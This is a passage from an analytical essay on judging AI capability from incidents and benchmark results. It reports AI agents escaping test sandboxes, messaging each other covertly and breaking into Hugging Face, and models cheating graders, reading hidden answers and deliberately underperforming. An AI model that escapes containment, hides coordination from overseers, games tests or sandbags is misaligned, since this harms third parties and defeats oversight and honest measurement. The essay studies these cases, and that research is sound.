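| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Runs are a better unit to count than actions. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, but UK AISI says that the 19 were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. If the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, the chance of Mythos 5 having at least nine of the ten out-of-bounds runs would be about 2 per cent.

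However, the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. Mythos 5 was probably more prone to such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 2 per cent in this table is weaker evidence of that than it would be if the runs had been independent.

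It is even weaker evidence that the other five models are safe. They averaged about nine runs each. A model that went out of bounds as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would have a 77 per cent chance of staying in bounds for nine independent runs. Even at Mythos 5's higher rate, the chance would be 12 per cent.

### How cases reach the public

Most incidents become public without any count of attempts. The number that the public hears about is roughly

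published cases = runs × rate per run × share noticed × share published

and only the second term on the right is a fact about how the models behave.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, shows how much the last term can matter. METR took 24 of the cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from a single OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 18 came from METR's own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and picked the ones it thought most interesting.

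The public cases include 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, but this difference may reflect how much each company publishes rather than how often its models misbehave. If each company had 300 such cases, and Anthropic described 7 per cent of them in detail while OpenAI described 1 per cent, the public counts would be the same. Thirteen of Anthropic's 21 cases involve one model, Mythos Preview, so a single unusually detailed system card could account for much of the difference. There are no public cases from Google or Meta, but that isn't evidence that their models behave better. **A company that publishes more will look worse in any such count**, which gives the others a reason to publish less.

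METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Its access to private information was also limited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies could withdraw silently or redact information about themselves. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between them.

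Outsiders sometimes find cases that no developer has announced. The research organisation Transluce publishes examples of agent activity on the public internet. Its *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's report that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. The report did not establish that any attempt worked, but it covers developers that supplied none of METR's public cases.

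The share of cases that anyone notices varies just as much. Hugging Face and OpenAI both spotted the July intrusion (Fortune, 2026), whereas Anthropic learned of its incidents only by reviewing old records. It might not have looked if OpenAI had not published first. One disclosure can prompt a search that leads to several more, so reports cluster even if the events did not. The burst of news in summer 2026 came partly because companies had started checking. That August, TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* described models as escaping from tests "at unprecedented rates", but Anthropic's four incidents had begun as early as January.

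Many more cases have stayed private. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. The incidents varied widely in severity and included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Her sources said the companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small rate can produce a large total. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs of a test it could solve only by escaping. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents.

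To compare models fairly, testers need to give each the same opportunities and publish every result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did this at UK AISI with eight models and 100 simulated scenarios based on the institute's own incident. They measured how often each model carried an attack on an outsider through to its final stage. Anthropic's models ranged from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to zero for Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's from 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to zero for GPT-5.5. The rates vary so much within each company that a single figure for either company's models would mean very little.

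Giving each model the same number of attempts did not remove every problem. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this explained the models' low scores.

### Whether the disclosures were advertising

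Some critics think companies publicise these incidents because they make the models look powerful. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argued in Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026) that the real story behind OpenAI's disclosure was the company's failure to contain its own test, which harmed a third party, and that the warning about an unreleased model's abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Ilia Kolochenko, who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told TechRadar that Anthropic's disclosure looked like a marketing move in response to the attention OpenAI had received. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" earlier that year.

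The main reply is that the disclosures hurt the companies that made them. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed a "kill switch" bill, according to a news report carried by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. As more cases came out in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *AI+* (2026) described them as trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. LawAI, which works on law and AI, defends mandatory incident reporting partly on the grounds that companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events, a concern that would make little sense if disclosure were simply good publicity.

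A disclosure can harm a company and still flatter it, so the harm doesn't refute Gkoutzis. His charge fits OpenAI's announcement better than Anthropic's. OpenAI described models that had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw, which is impressive. Anthropic's statements were poor advertising. It wrote that its models had used basic techniques, and it later withdrew part of its defence of them, admitting that it had made overly strong claims about what they believed. But Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion independently, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep it quiet whatever its motives.

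A company's motive for reporting a success matters to someone judging capability mainly because it could affect which results the company leaves out. Nobody in these disputes seriously doubts that the Hugging Face intrusion happened. But a company that wanted to advertise would publish its most striking successes and say little about its failures, so readers would know only that there was at least one success. A company can largely answer the charge of advertising by publishing the number of attempts, as Anthropic did. UK AISI, which has no model to sell, also published its count.

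### When a rare success still counts

All of this concerns what a success reveals about a model's rate of success. Some people care more about what a success costs. On average, a model needs 1/*p* attempts per success, so

cost per success = cost per attempt / *p*

Suppose each attempt costs $2. A success then costs $2,000 on average if 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, and $20,000 if 1 in 10,000 does. The evidence strongly favoured the lower rate, which makes the attack ten times as expensive, but an attacker who expects to gain $1 million from one success would go ahead at either rate.

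People who sell security tools make the same kind of comparison. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company Aisle, describes a system that combines several models with his company's own scaffold. Aisle says it finds bugs in well-defended software at a fraction of the cost of the brute-force approach that the most advanced models use. Aisle has a product to sell, but cost is a sensible basis for the comparison, since a customer doesn't mind how many attempts failed before the system found each bug.

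Large numbers of attempts help only if failing has few consequences. An attacker whose failed attempts alert the target may get just a few tries. Someone also needs a way to tell which attempt succeeded. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program can check the answer almost for free. If each attempt costs $2 and 1 in 1,000 succeeds, a success then costs about $2,000. If an expert had to spend $50 of time checking each attempt, it would cost $52,000.

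Developers make huge numbers of attempts without meaning to. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of doing something dangerous in each run, a tester who watched a thousand runs would almost certainly not see it. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and in that many runs it would happen about 480 times.

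## List what the environment and the people supplied

A count of attempts shows how often a system succeeds, but not what the environment and the people supplied when it did. Observers can find that out by using the same checklist after every incident.

| Item | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Tools | Which programs, databases and services could the system use? |
| Permissions | Which accounts, files and machines could it read or change? |
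| Network access | What could it reach, directly or through other machines? |
| Safeguards | Which refusals, filters and monitors were off? |
| Time and tokens | How long could it run, and how much text could it generate? |
| Agents | How many were running, and could they exchange information? |
| Feedback | Could it learn from the scorer whether an answer was right? |
| Hints | What did the prompt or earlier training give away about the solution? |
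| Choice of problem | Who picked the task, and what did they know about its difficulty? |
| Human rescue | Did anyone correct, restart or steer the system when it got stuck? |

For each item, the observer should ask whether it would be present in the setting they want to draw conclusions about, and whether the test's designers planned it. People easily confuse these questions. An item isn't necessarily a fluke because it was unplanned, since passwords exposed by mistake are very common. Planned items can also be rare, such as a computing budget far larger than any customer gets.

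The list is easy to fill in when a developer openly reports the help it gave. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes a project in which Claude designed small proteins that latch onto a chosen target. Anthropic gave it a prompt of about 16,000 words, up to 12,500 hours of time on advanced chips, and established open-source design tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside companies then made and tested the proteins. A drug company could supply all of this itself, so the result is good evidence of what such a company could do with Claude, but much weaker evidence of what Claude would do with a one-line request and no tools.

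Hints can matter as much as computing power. Anthropic describes a rare-disease team that found Claude's default approach to diagnosis very different from a clinician's. The team interviewed an expert, wrote down their method step by step and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. A hospital using Claude without those instructions should not expect the same performance.

An environment can also make an AI look less capable than it is. Anthropic cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who built a small web app with AI and then spent a week setting up logins, payments and hosting on websites designed for people. An agent that failed at that stage might still be an excellent programmer. Observers should therefore also list what the environment lacked.

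### What OpenAI's agents had in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a system has to exploit a software flaw to recover a hidden text. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure its models' maximum hacking ability, so it made them less likely to refuse such tasks and ran them without classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous uses of its products. The test machines had no direct internet access. OpenAI intended them to reach only an internal service for installing software packages.

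OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when the company was training the internal research model that later drove the attack. During training, agents found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the training environments. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July, agents had regained both internet access and a way to communicate. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and had gained control of an OpenAI research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI did not link the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

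The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research later studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages, and that 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. It thinks they achieved far more by pooling their work and computing power than any of them could have alone. The attack is therefore evidence of what a large group of agents can do with pooled computing power, and much weaker evidence about a single run.

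Early commentary could not take this into account. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quoted Kyle Ryan, of the security startup Pensar, as being impressed by the "autonomy and endurance" of an agent that took 17,600 actions in four and a half days. If 700 agents shared those actions equally, each took about 25. But some individual runs were very long. OpenAI gave the models a range of token budgets, some far larger than its customers can get, and the agents that drove the incident used a very large amount of reasoning.

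The choice of problems also mattered. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had correctly answered 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident, 93 per cent came from these 198, so each unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents with unsolved tasks probably also ran for longer and had more time to find the messages, which may explain part of the difference. But OpenAI considers the agents' failure to give up on apparently impossible tasks one of the main causes of the incident. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions an earlier case at UK AISI, in which a model accidentally given an impossible challenge tried to access the evaluation infrastructure.

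The agents had no feedback from the scorer, which affected what they did. OpenAI originally reported that they attacked Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that most of those that attacked did so to learn how they would be scored. The agents had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, and the attack did not improve their results.

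ExploitGym gives agents known flaws and tests whether they can turn them into working attacks (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Nobody pointed out the flaws in OpenAI's or Hugging Face's systems, so the agents had to find those flaws themselves. But the internal model may have had some relevant practice. During a training run that contributed to it, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environments, and the training process rewarded this. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt it gave the agents, so what the prompt supplied is unknown.

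None of the published accounts mentions a person helping the agents when they got stuck. The agents did not ask for help either. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to the misbehaviour, and that no agent did.

A list made at the start of the test would have missed most of this. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that a long-running task can acquire new capabilities as it proceeds, and that testers should reassess it after each change. After an incident, it also helps to separate what people gave the system from what it obtained for itself. OpenAI supplied a package service with a flaw that nobody knew about, and the agents used the flaw to get internet access, which OpenAI had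 not supplied.

### Is using an unplanned affordance a capability?

Andrew Soltan, a clinical lecturer and engineering research fellow at Oxford, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the incident "only happened here because the safety guardrails were intentionally turned off". Other experts blamed the way people had set up the systems. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to the package service was "entirely unnecessary", because someone else could have fetched the packages for them. Colin Shea-Blymyer, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said "the front door was left open" on some of the outside accounts the agents had used.

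OpenAI's later tests partly support Soltan. OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests, but these are the right comparisons.

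However, these safeguards mostly concern propensity and containment. A refusal stops a model from using an ability, and a monitor lets people interrupt it. Removing them can't give a model the skill to find a flaw in unfamiliar software. Soltan explains why the attack happened in that test and not in ordinary use of ChatGPT, but the models still needed the ability to carry it out. He seems to accept this, since his larger worry is that people will remove the safeguards from openly released models. His "only" is also a little strong, because if a model attacked infrastructure in one run in ten without safeguards, safeguards that cut the rate a hundredfold would still leave one run in a thousand.

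On the opposing view, finding and using an unplanned affordance is itself a capability. Epoch AI, which had thought the models capable of such an attack, says it required at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. As with Gibson's affordances, only a system with enough skill and persistence could use them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

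"Previously unknown" means only that nobody had reported a flaw, which may be because it was hard to find or because nobody had looked. Security researchers who studied Hugging Face's account of the attack told reporters that the techniques were old, and Ryan called the attack "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Most of the 17,600 actions failed. But an attack requires at least as much skill as its hardest step. The agents needed little skill to use exposed passwords and considerably more to find new flaws and combine them.

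OpenAI's repairs in early July provide better evidence because they amounted to an accidental re-run, which the o1-preview episode lacked. The security team blocked a route that the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but the agents found new routes almost immediately. Their success did not depend on one particular flaw, which is much more likely if the ability is fairly general than if it was a lucky accident.

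The re-run is a limited test of whether the skill carries over to other places, because the rebuilt service was the same product on the same network and the model had trained on OpenAI's infrastructure. Hugging Face's systems are a stronger test, since OpenAI had not trained the agents there. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also reproduced one of the exploits, though copying an attack is easier than discovering it. **The most informative comparison would be to run older models in the same environment, with the same safeguards off and the same number of agents.** If they failed, the attack would be good evidence of an advance in capability, but if they also broke out, the conditions would explain most of the success.

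Soltan and his critics are answering different questions. The missing safeguards and poor containment explain much of why an attack occurred, and they should weigh heavily in a forecast of how a well-protected product will behave. But they are a poor reason to think the models less capable, because a series of flaws that a system has to discover and combine probably helps a strong model much more than an ordinary one.

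### Rare accidents and ordinary weaknesses

Some of the conditions in OpenAI's test were very unusual, while others exist in almost any large organisation.

| Condition in July 2026 | Did OpenAI plan it? | How common is it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced refusals and no classifiers | Yes | Rare in commercial products, easy to arrange with an open model |
| Very large token budgets | Yes | Rare, but getting cheaper |
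| Training on the same network | Yes, for other purposes | Rare for an outside attacker |
| Contact among 1,200 agents | No | Rare by accident, easy to arrange on purpose |
| Tasks that may be impossible | Partly | Common |
| A package service with unknown flaws | The service but not the flaws | Common |
| Exposed passwords and open connections | No | Common |
| Warnings that reached nobody in time | No | Common |

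The ratings in the last column are rough judgements, but several sources support them. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* calls the reduced refusals, the large computing budget and an objective that encouraged persistence highly unusual. It contrasts them with the old systems and inherited permissions that large organisations have built up over decades. Recorded Future sells security services, so it benefits when companies think they are vulnerable, but the details of the incident support its account. The agents used passwords that people had exposed on the public internet, and got into a system that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open. Hugging Face's security tools detected the attack but did not alert anyone soon enough. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) includes a repair to ensure that serious warnings reach a responder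 within minutes on any day of the week.

Impossible tasks are surely common as well. People routinely ask agents to fix a bug in the wrong file or fetch data from a service that has closed. They do not usually give the agent days to keep trying, so it matters that the impossible tasks and the huge budgets occurred together in July.

Missing safeguards are rare for a company using ChatGPT in its accounts department, but they may not be for a criminal. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that stripping the safeguards from an open-source model is "trivial". Experts told Axios in July that such models would be able to repeat the attack within months. The incident can therefore be strong evidence about what attackers will soon be able to do, while being weak evidence about a customer's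 risk of an agent misbehaving.

Any particular flaw is nearly always an accident, but we should often expect an environment to contain some flaw. Suppose an agent can reach 20 services, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that it can use. The chance of at least one usable flaw is 88 per cent. If the owner makes one service perfectly secure, the chance falls only to 86 per cent. Anyone who dismisses an incident because the owner has fixed the flaw is assuming that the other 19 services are sound.

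The incident does not show what share of organisations have weaknesses like these. The agents tried many approaches, and the public knows mostly about those that worked. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to access its stores of credentials and encryption keys. He also warns against treating one unusual evaluation as a base rate. He concludes that capability becomes more dangerous when permissions, network paths, time and weak containment coincide. This seems right, so a forecaster should estimate how often these conditions occur together as well as how common each one is.

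### Two discoveries with disputed help

The same questions arise when an AI system makes a scientific discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

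Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If this is correct, the Copenhagen team's conversations did not give Claude the answer. Mestre, who had not alleged deliberate copying, thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's reply about transcripts doesn't address that possibility.

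Guidance could make a large difference. Someone has to choose which databases to search and which patterns are worth reporting, and an expert who already suspects where new systems are likely to be can choose much better than a novice. Even if the agents did every step of the search themselves, they could still have depended on that advice. To judge how much they did unaided, an outsider would need to see the prompts, any corrections people made during the 21 hours, and the other leads the agents produced.

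The overlap with the Copenhagen work matters even if Claude had no help from it. If two groups reached the same finding at about the same time, specialists probably already had access to the necessary data and methods. The agents' success would still be impressive, especially for its speed, but less surprising than a finding no human group was close to. The finding's scientific importance was also hard to judge, because as of early October nobody knew what the new system did.

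OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, which led to a similar dispute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that the agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

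The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports his claim that this work influenced OpenAI's direction. OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work. It also says Buckmaster's prompts to Codex over the previous two months could not have influenced its model, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026).

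The proof is correct whichever side is right, since a computer has checked it, but the dispute affects how much the proof shows about the agents' unaided ability. Even if Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents still turned an approach into a complete proof of a famous open problem in less than four days. If OpenAI is right, the agents may also have chosen the approach themselves, although OpenAI's staff could still have suggested one.

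Choosing the approach might be the harder part. Suppose there were 20 plausible methods and only one could work. Without guidance, agents might divide their 880,000 hours equally and spend 44,000 on the right method. A single sentence from someone who knew which method was promising would let them spend all 880,000 hours on it, 20 times as much. Checking the proof for copied passages would not reveal this help, because the sentence would contain none of the proof.

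Later events suggest that such a tip would have been valuable. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that speeds can become infinite with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. But the success of their research isn't evidence that OpenAI knew about it. Dated prompts and logs from before the 88-hour run would be evidence if they showed who first proposed the method and what that person or agent had already read.

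## Check that the success was at the intended task

Someone who knows exactly what help a system had can still misinterpret why it passed a test. Automatic scorers usually check only the final output, and a system can often produce an output that passes without doing what the test's designers intended. Suppose an agent must fix a bug in a public software project, and a scorer then runs checks on the code. The agent could pass in at least four ways.

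| How the agent passed | What the pass is evidence of | Likely result on a new bug in private code |
|---|---|---|
| It found the fault and fixed it | Skill at fixing such bugs | A good chance of a real fix |
| It copied the fix from a later version of the project | Skill at searching for useful material | A fix only if the answer is within reach |
| It remembered the fix from its training data | Having seen this fix before | Unknown |
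| It changed the checks so that they always pass | Skill at finding weaknesses in a scorer | Perhaps a pass, but the bug is still there |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found several kinds of cheating in the logs of its own tests. Models had looked up walkthroughs of hacking exercises, crashed servers instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and disabled checks in code. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which a model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the scoring system.

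For measurement, CAISI considers whether a solution went against the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. This makes sense for measuring capability, because an agent that stumbles on the answer has shown no more skill at the task than one that went looking for it. What the model understood matters more for judging its propensities.

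Testers can sometimes find out how a system passed a test by blocking one of the ways it could have done so. When Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15 per cent. To rule out remembered answers, testers can use material that appeared after the model's training data ends. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes how GPT-5.4 built a working attack from a flaw first reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it can't have remembered a published solution.

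Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. If that pattern continues, a pass will become harder to interpret as models improve.

A perfect score can come from a system with no ability at the intended task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to exploit the benchmarks' scoring software. It scored 100 per cent on six benchmarks, about 98 per cent on GAIA and 73 per cent on a test of computer use, without solving any tasks. Since the researchers designed it to do this, its scores don't show how often ordinary models cheat.

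### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can spoil a large, careful measurement as easily as a single result. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes successfully half the time.

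*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR times professionals on most of the tasks, normally gives the model six runs at each, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The curve has the same shape as the one used in educational testing, with task length in place of difficulty. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

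The test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, consists mainly of software engineering, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks in January, and revised or removed some tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. Thirty-one tasks take a person eight hours or more, but only five take 16 or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

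METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had tested on the same scaffold, though it thinks the prompts and task wording can also affect the rate.

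The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

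Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task six times, solves it honestly twice, fails once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 83 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the testers exclude those runs. If the model cheats in all six runs, the first two methods give zero and 100 per cent, and the third leaves no data. METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the runs with cheating.

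Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, counting them as successes assumes it could, and leaving them out assumes it would have done as well in them as in its other runs at similar tasks. The last assumption is probably too generous, because a model has more reason to cheat on tasks it finds hard.

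METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. They depend on how METR detected and counted cheating, and they extend beyond the range the task suite can measure. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and even the interval for the lowest estimate extends to 40 hours. The five longest tasks supply only about 30 runs, at six runs each.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. The comparison conveys the size of the gap well, but a better scale would not solve METR's problem, which was deciding how to count cheating. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That ranking mixes ability with propensity to cheat, since an equally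 skilled model that cheated less might have scored higher. Counting cheating as success would instead penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions, as CAISI points out.

Systematic measurement, which people who distrust anecdotes often recommend as the safe alternative, can still depend heavily on how runs are scored. METR's evaluation had well over a hundred tasks, repeated runs and human reviewers, and its result still varied 24-fold with one scoring decision. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of luck, but it can't show what the model did in them.

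The evaluation was still far more useful than an anecdote. METR had a standard rule and also published the alternatives, so readers could see how much depended on that rule. Even with every detected cheat counted as a failure, the interval starts at five hours, which is good evidence that the model could do some tasks that take a skilled person most of a working day.

METR did not rely on these numbers alone to assess the model's general capability. It also considered other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. The scores OpenAI shared are a weaker check than they seem unless someone has looked for cheating in the runs that produced them.

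### What the logs reveal

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should routinely examine what an agent received, what it did and how the scorer judged it. They read hundreds of logs from well-known benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from METR, UK AISI and other testers. They found that some scores were too high and others too low.

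Some scores were too high because agents had not done the intended task. Web-browsing agents went to the Hugging Face page that held the benchmark's data. Agents asked to reproduce a figure by running scripts read the result in a text file instead, and other agents returned fixed answers rather than writing a program to compute them.

Other scores were too low for reasons that had little to do with the ability being tested. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for at least half of the failures, and supplying a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10 per cent. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sets caused a 16 per cent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models refused to do a task, and the scorer recorded a failure. In one log, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

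Time limits also lower scores. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 per cent of tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview was still completing more tasks well after the standard two hours. Kirgis and colleagues note that a tight limit distorts a measurement of general hacking ability, but that if the benchmark is meant to test a particular model with a particular budget, the score is correct but may not apply elsewhere.

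Their own case study used the airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, asked two AI judges whether the scorer had been right, and checked the judges' answers by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed. Nine conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

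Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40 per cent across 13 models, so the average on the flawed tasks must have been only 1.6 per cent. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark hid about half of the agents' ability. That may be slightly too strong, because the agents might also have failed repaired versions of the tasks. Still, nearly all the failures on those 25 tasks were poor evidence of inability.

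The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked about equally reliable, but on 13 tasks in which the customer pushed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and break the airline's policy.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to know whether a success would survive a small change in the scaffold or environment, because a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do in practice. They are answering the objection that a win by an unforeseen route is still a win, and that evaluators have no business dictating the method. The objection is sound when the question is what damage a system could do in the setting where it succeeded. Their answer seems right for forecasts about any other setting, because the unforeseen route may not exist there.

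People can't read millions of pages of logs, so evaluators rely on AI judges, which also make mistakes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared two ways of finding cheating: looking closely at unusually high scores and having a model read the runs. Both raised so many false alarms that people had to check the results.

Both methods also missed real cases. In one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the AI reader found four cases of cheating and the high-score method found three, but only two cases appeared in both sets. If the high-score method caught half of all cases, as it did of the reader's, there were about six, one more than the two methods found together. The numbers are tiny, but they are a reason to treat any count of detected cheating as a minimum. Evaluators should also check whether the cheating worked, since attempts in runs that failed anyway do not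 inflate a score.

### When an unintended solution counts as a failure

ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running before the Hugging Face incident, has a scoring rule meant to deal with shortcuts. After an agent gets the hidden text, an AI judge reads the record of the run and counts it as a failure if the agent got in through a flaw other than the one the task supplied.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes David Spies's criticism of this design. He argues that the benchmark's creators knew their tasks had unintended solutions, but added a judge afterwards instead of taking the time to remove them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, adds that nobody tells the model which solution is intended, so a model that sees two possible solutions has to guess or look for the answer key.

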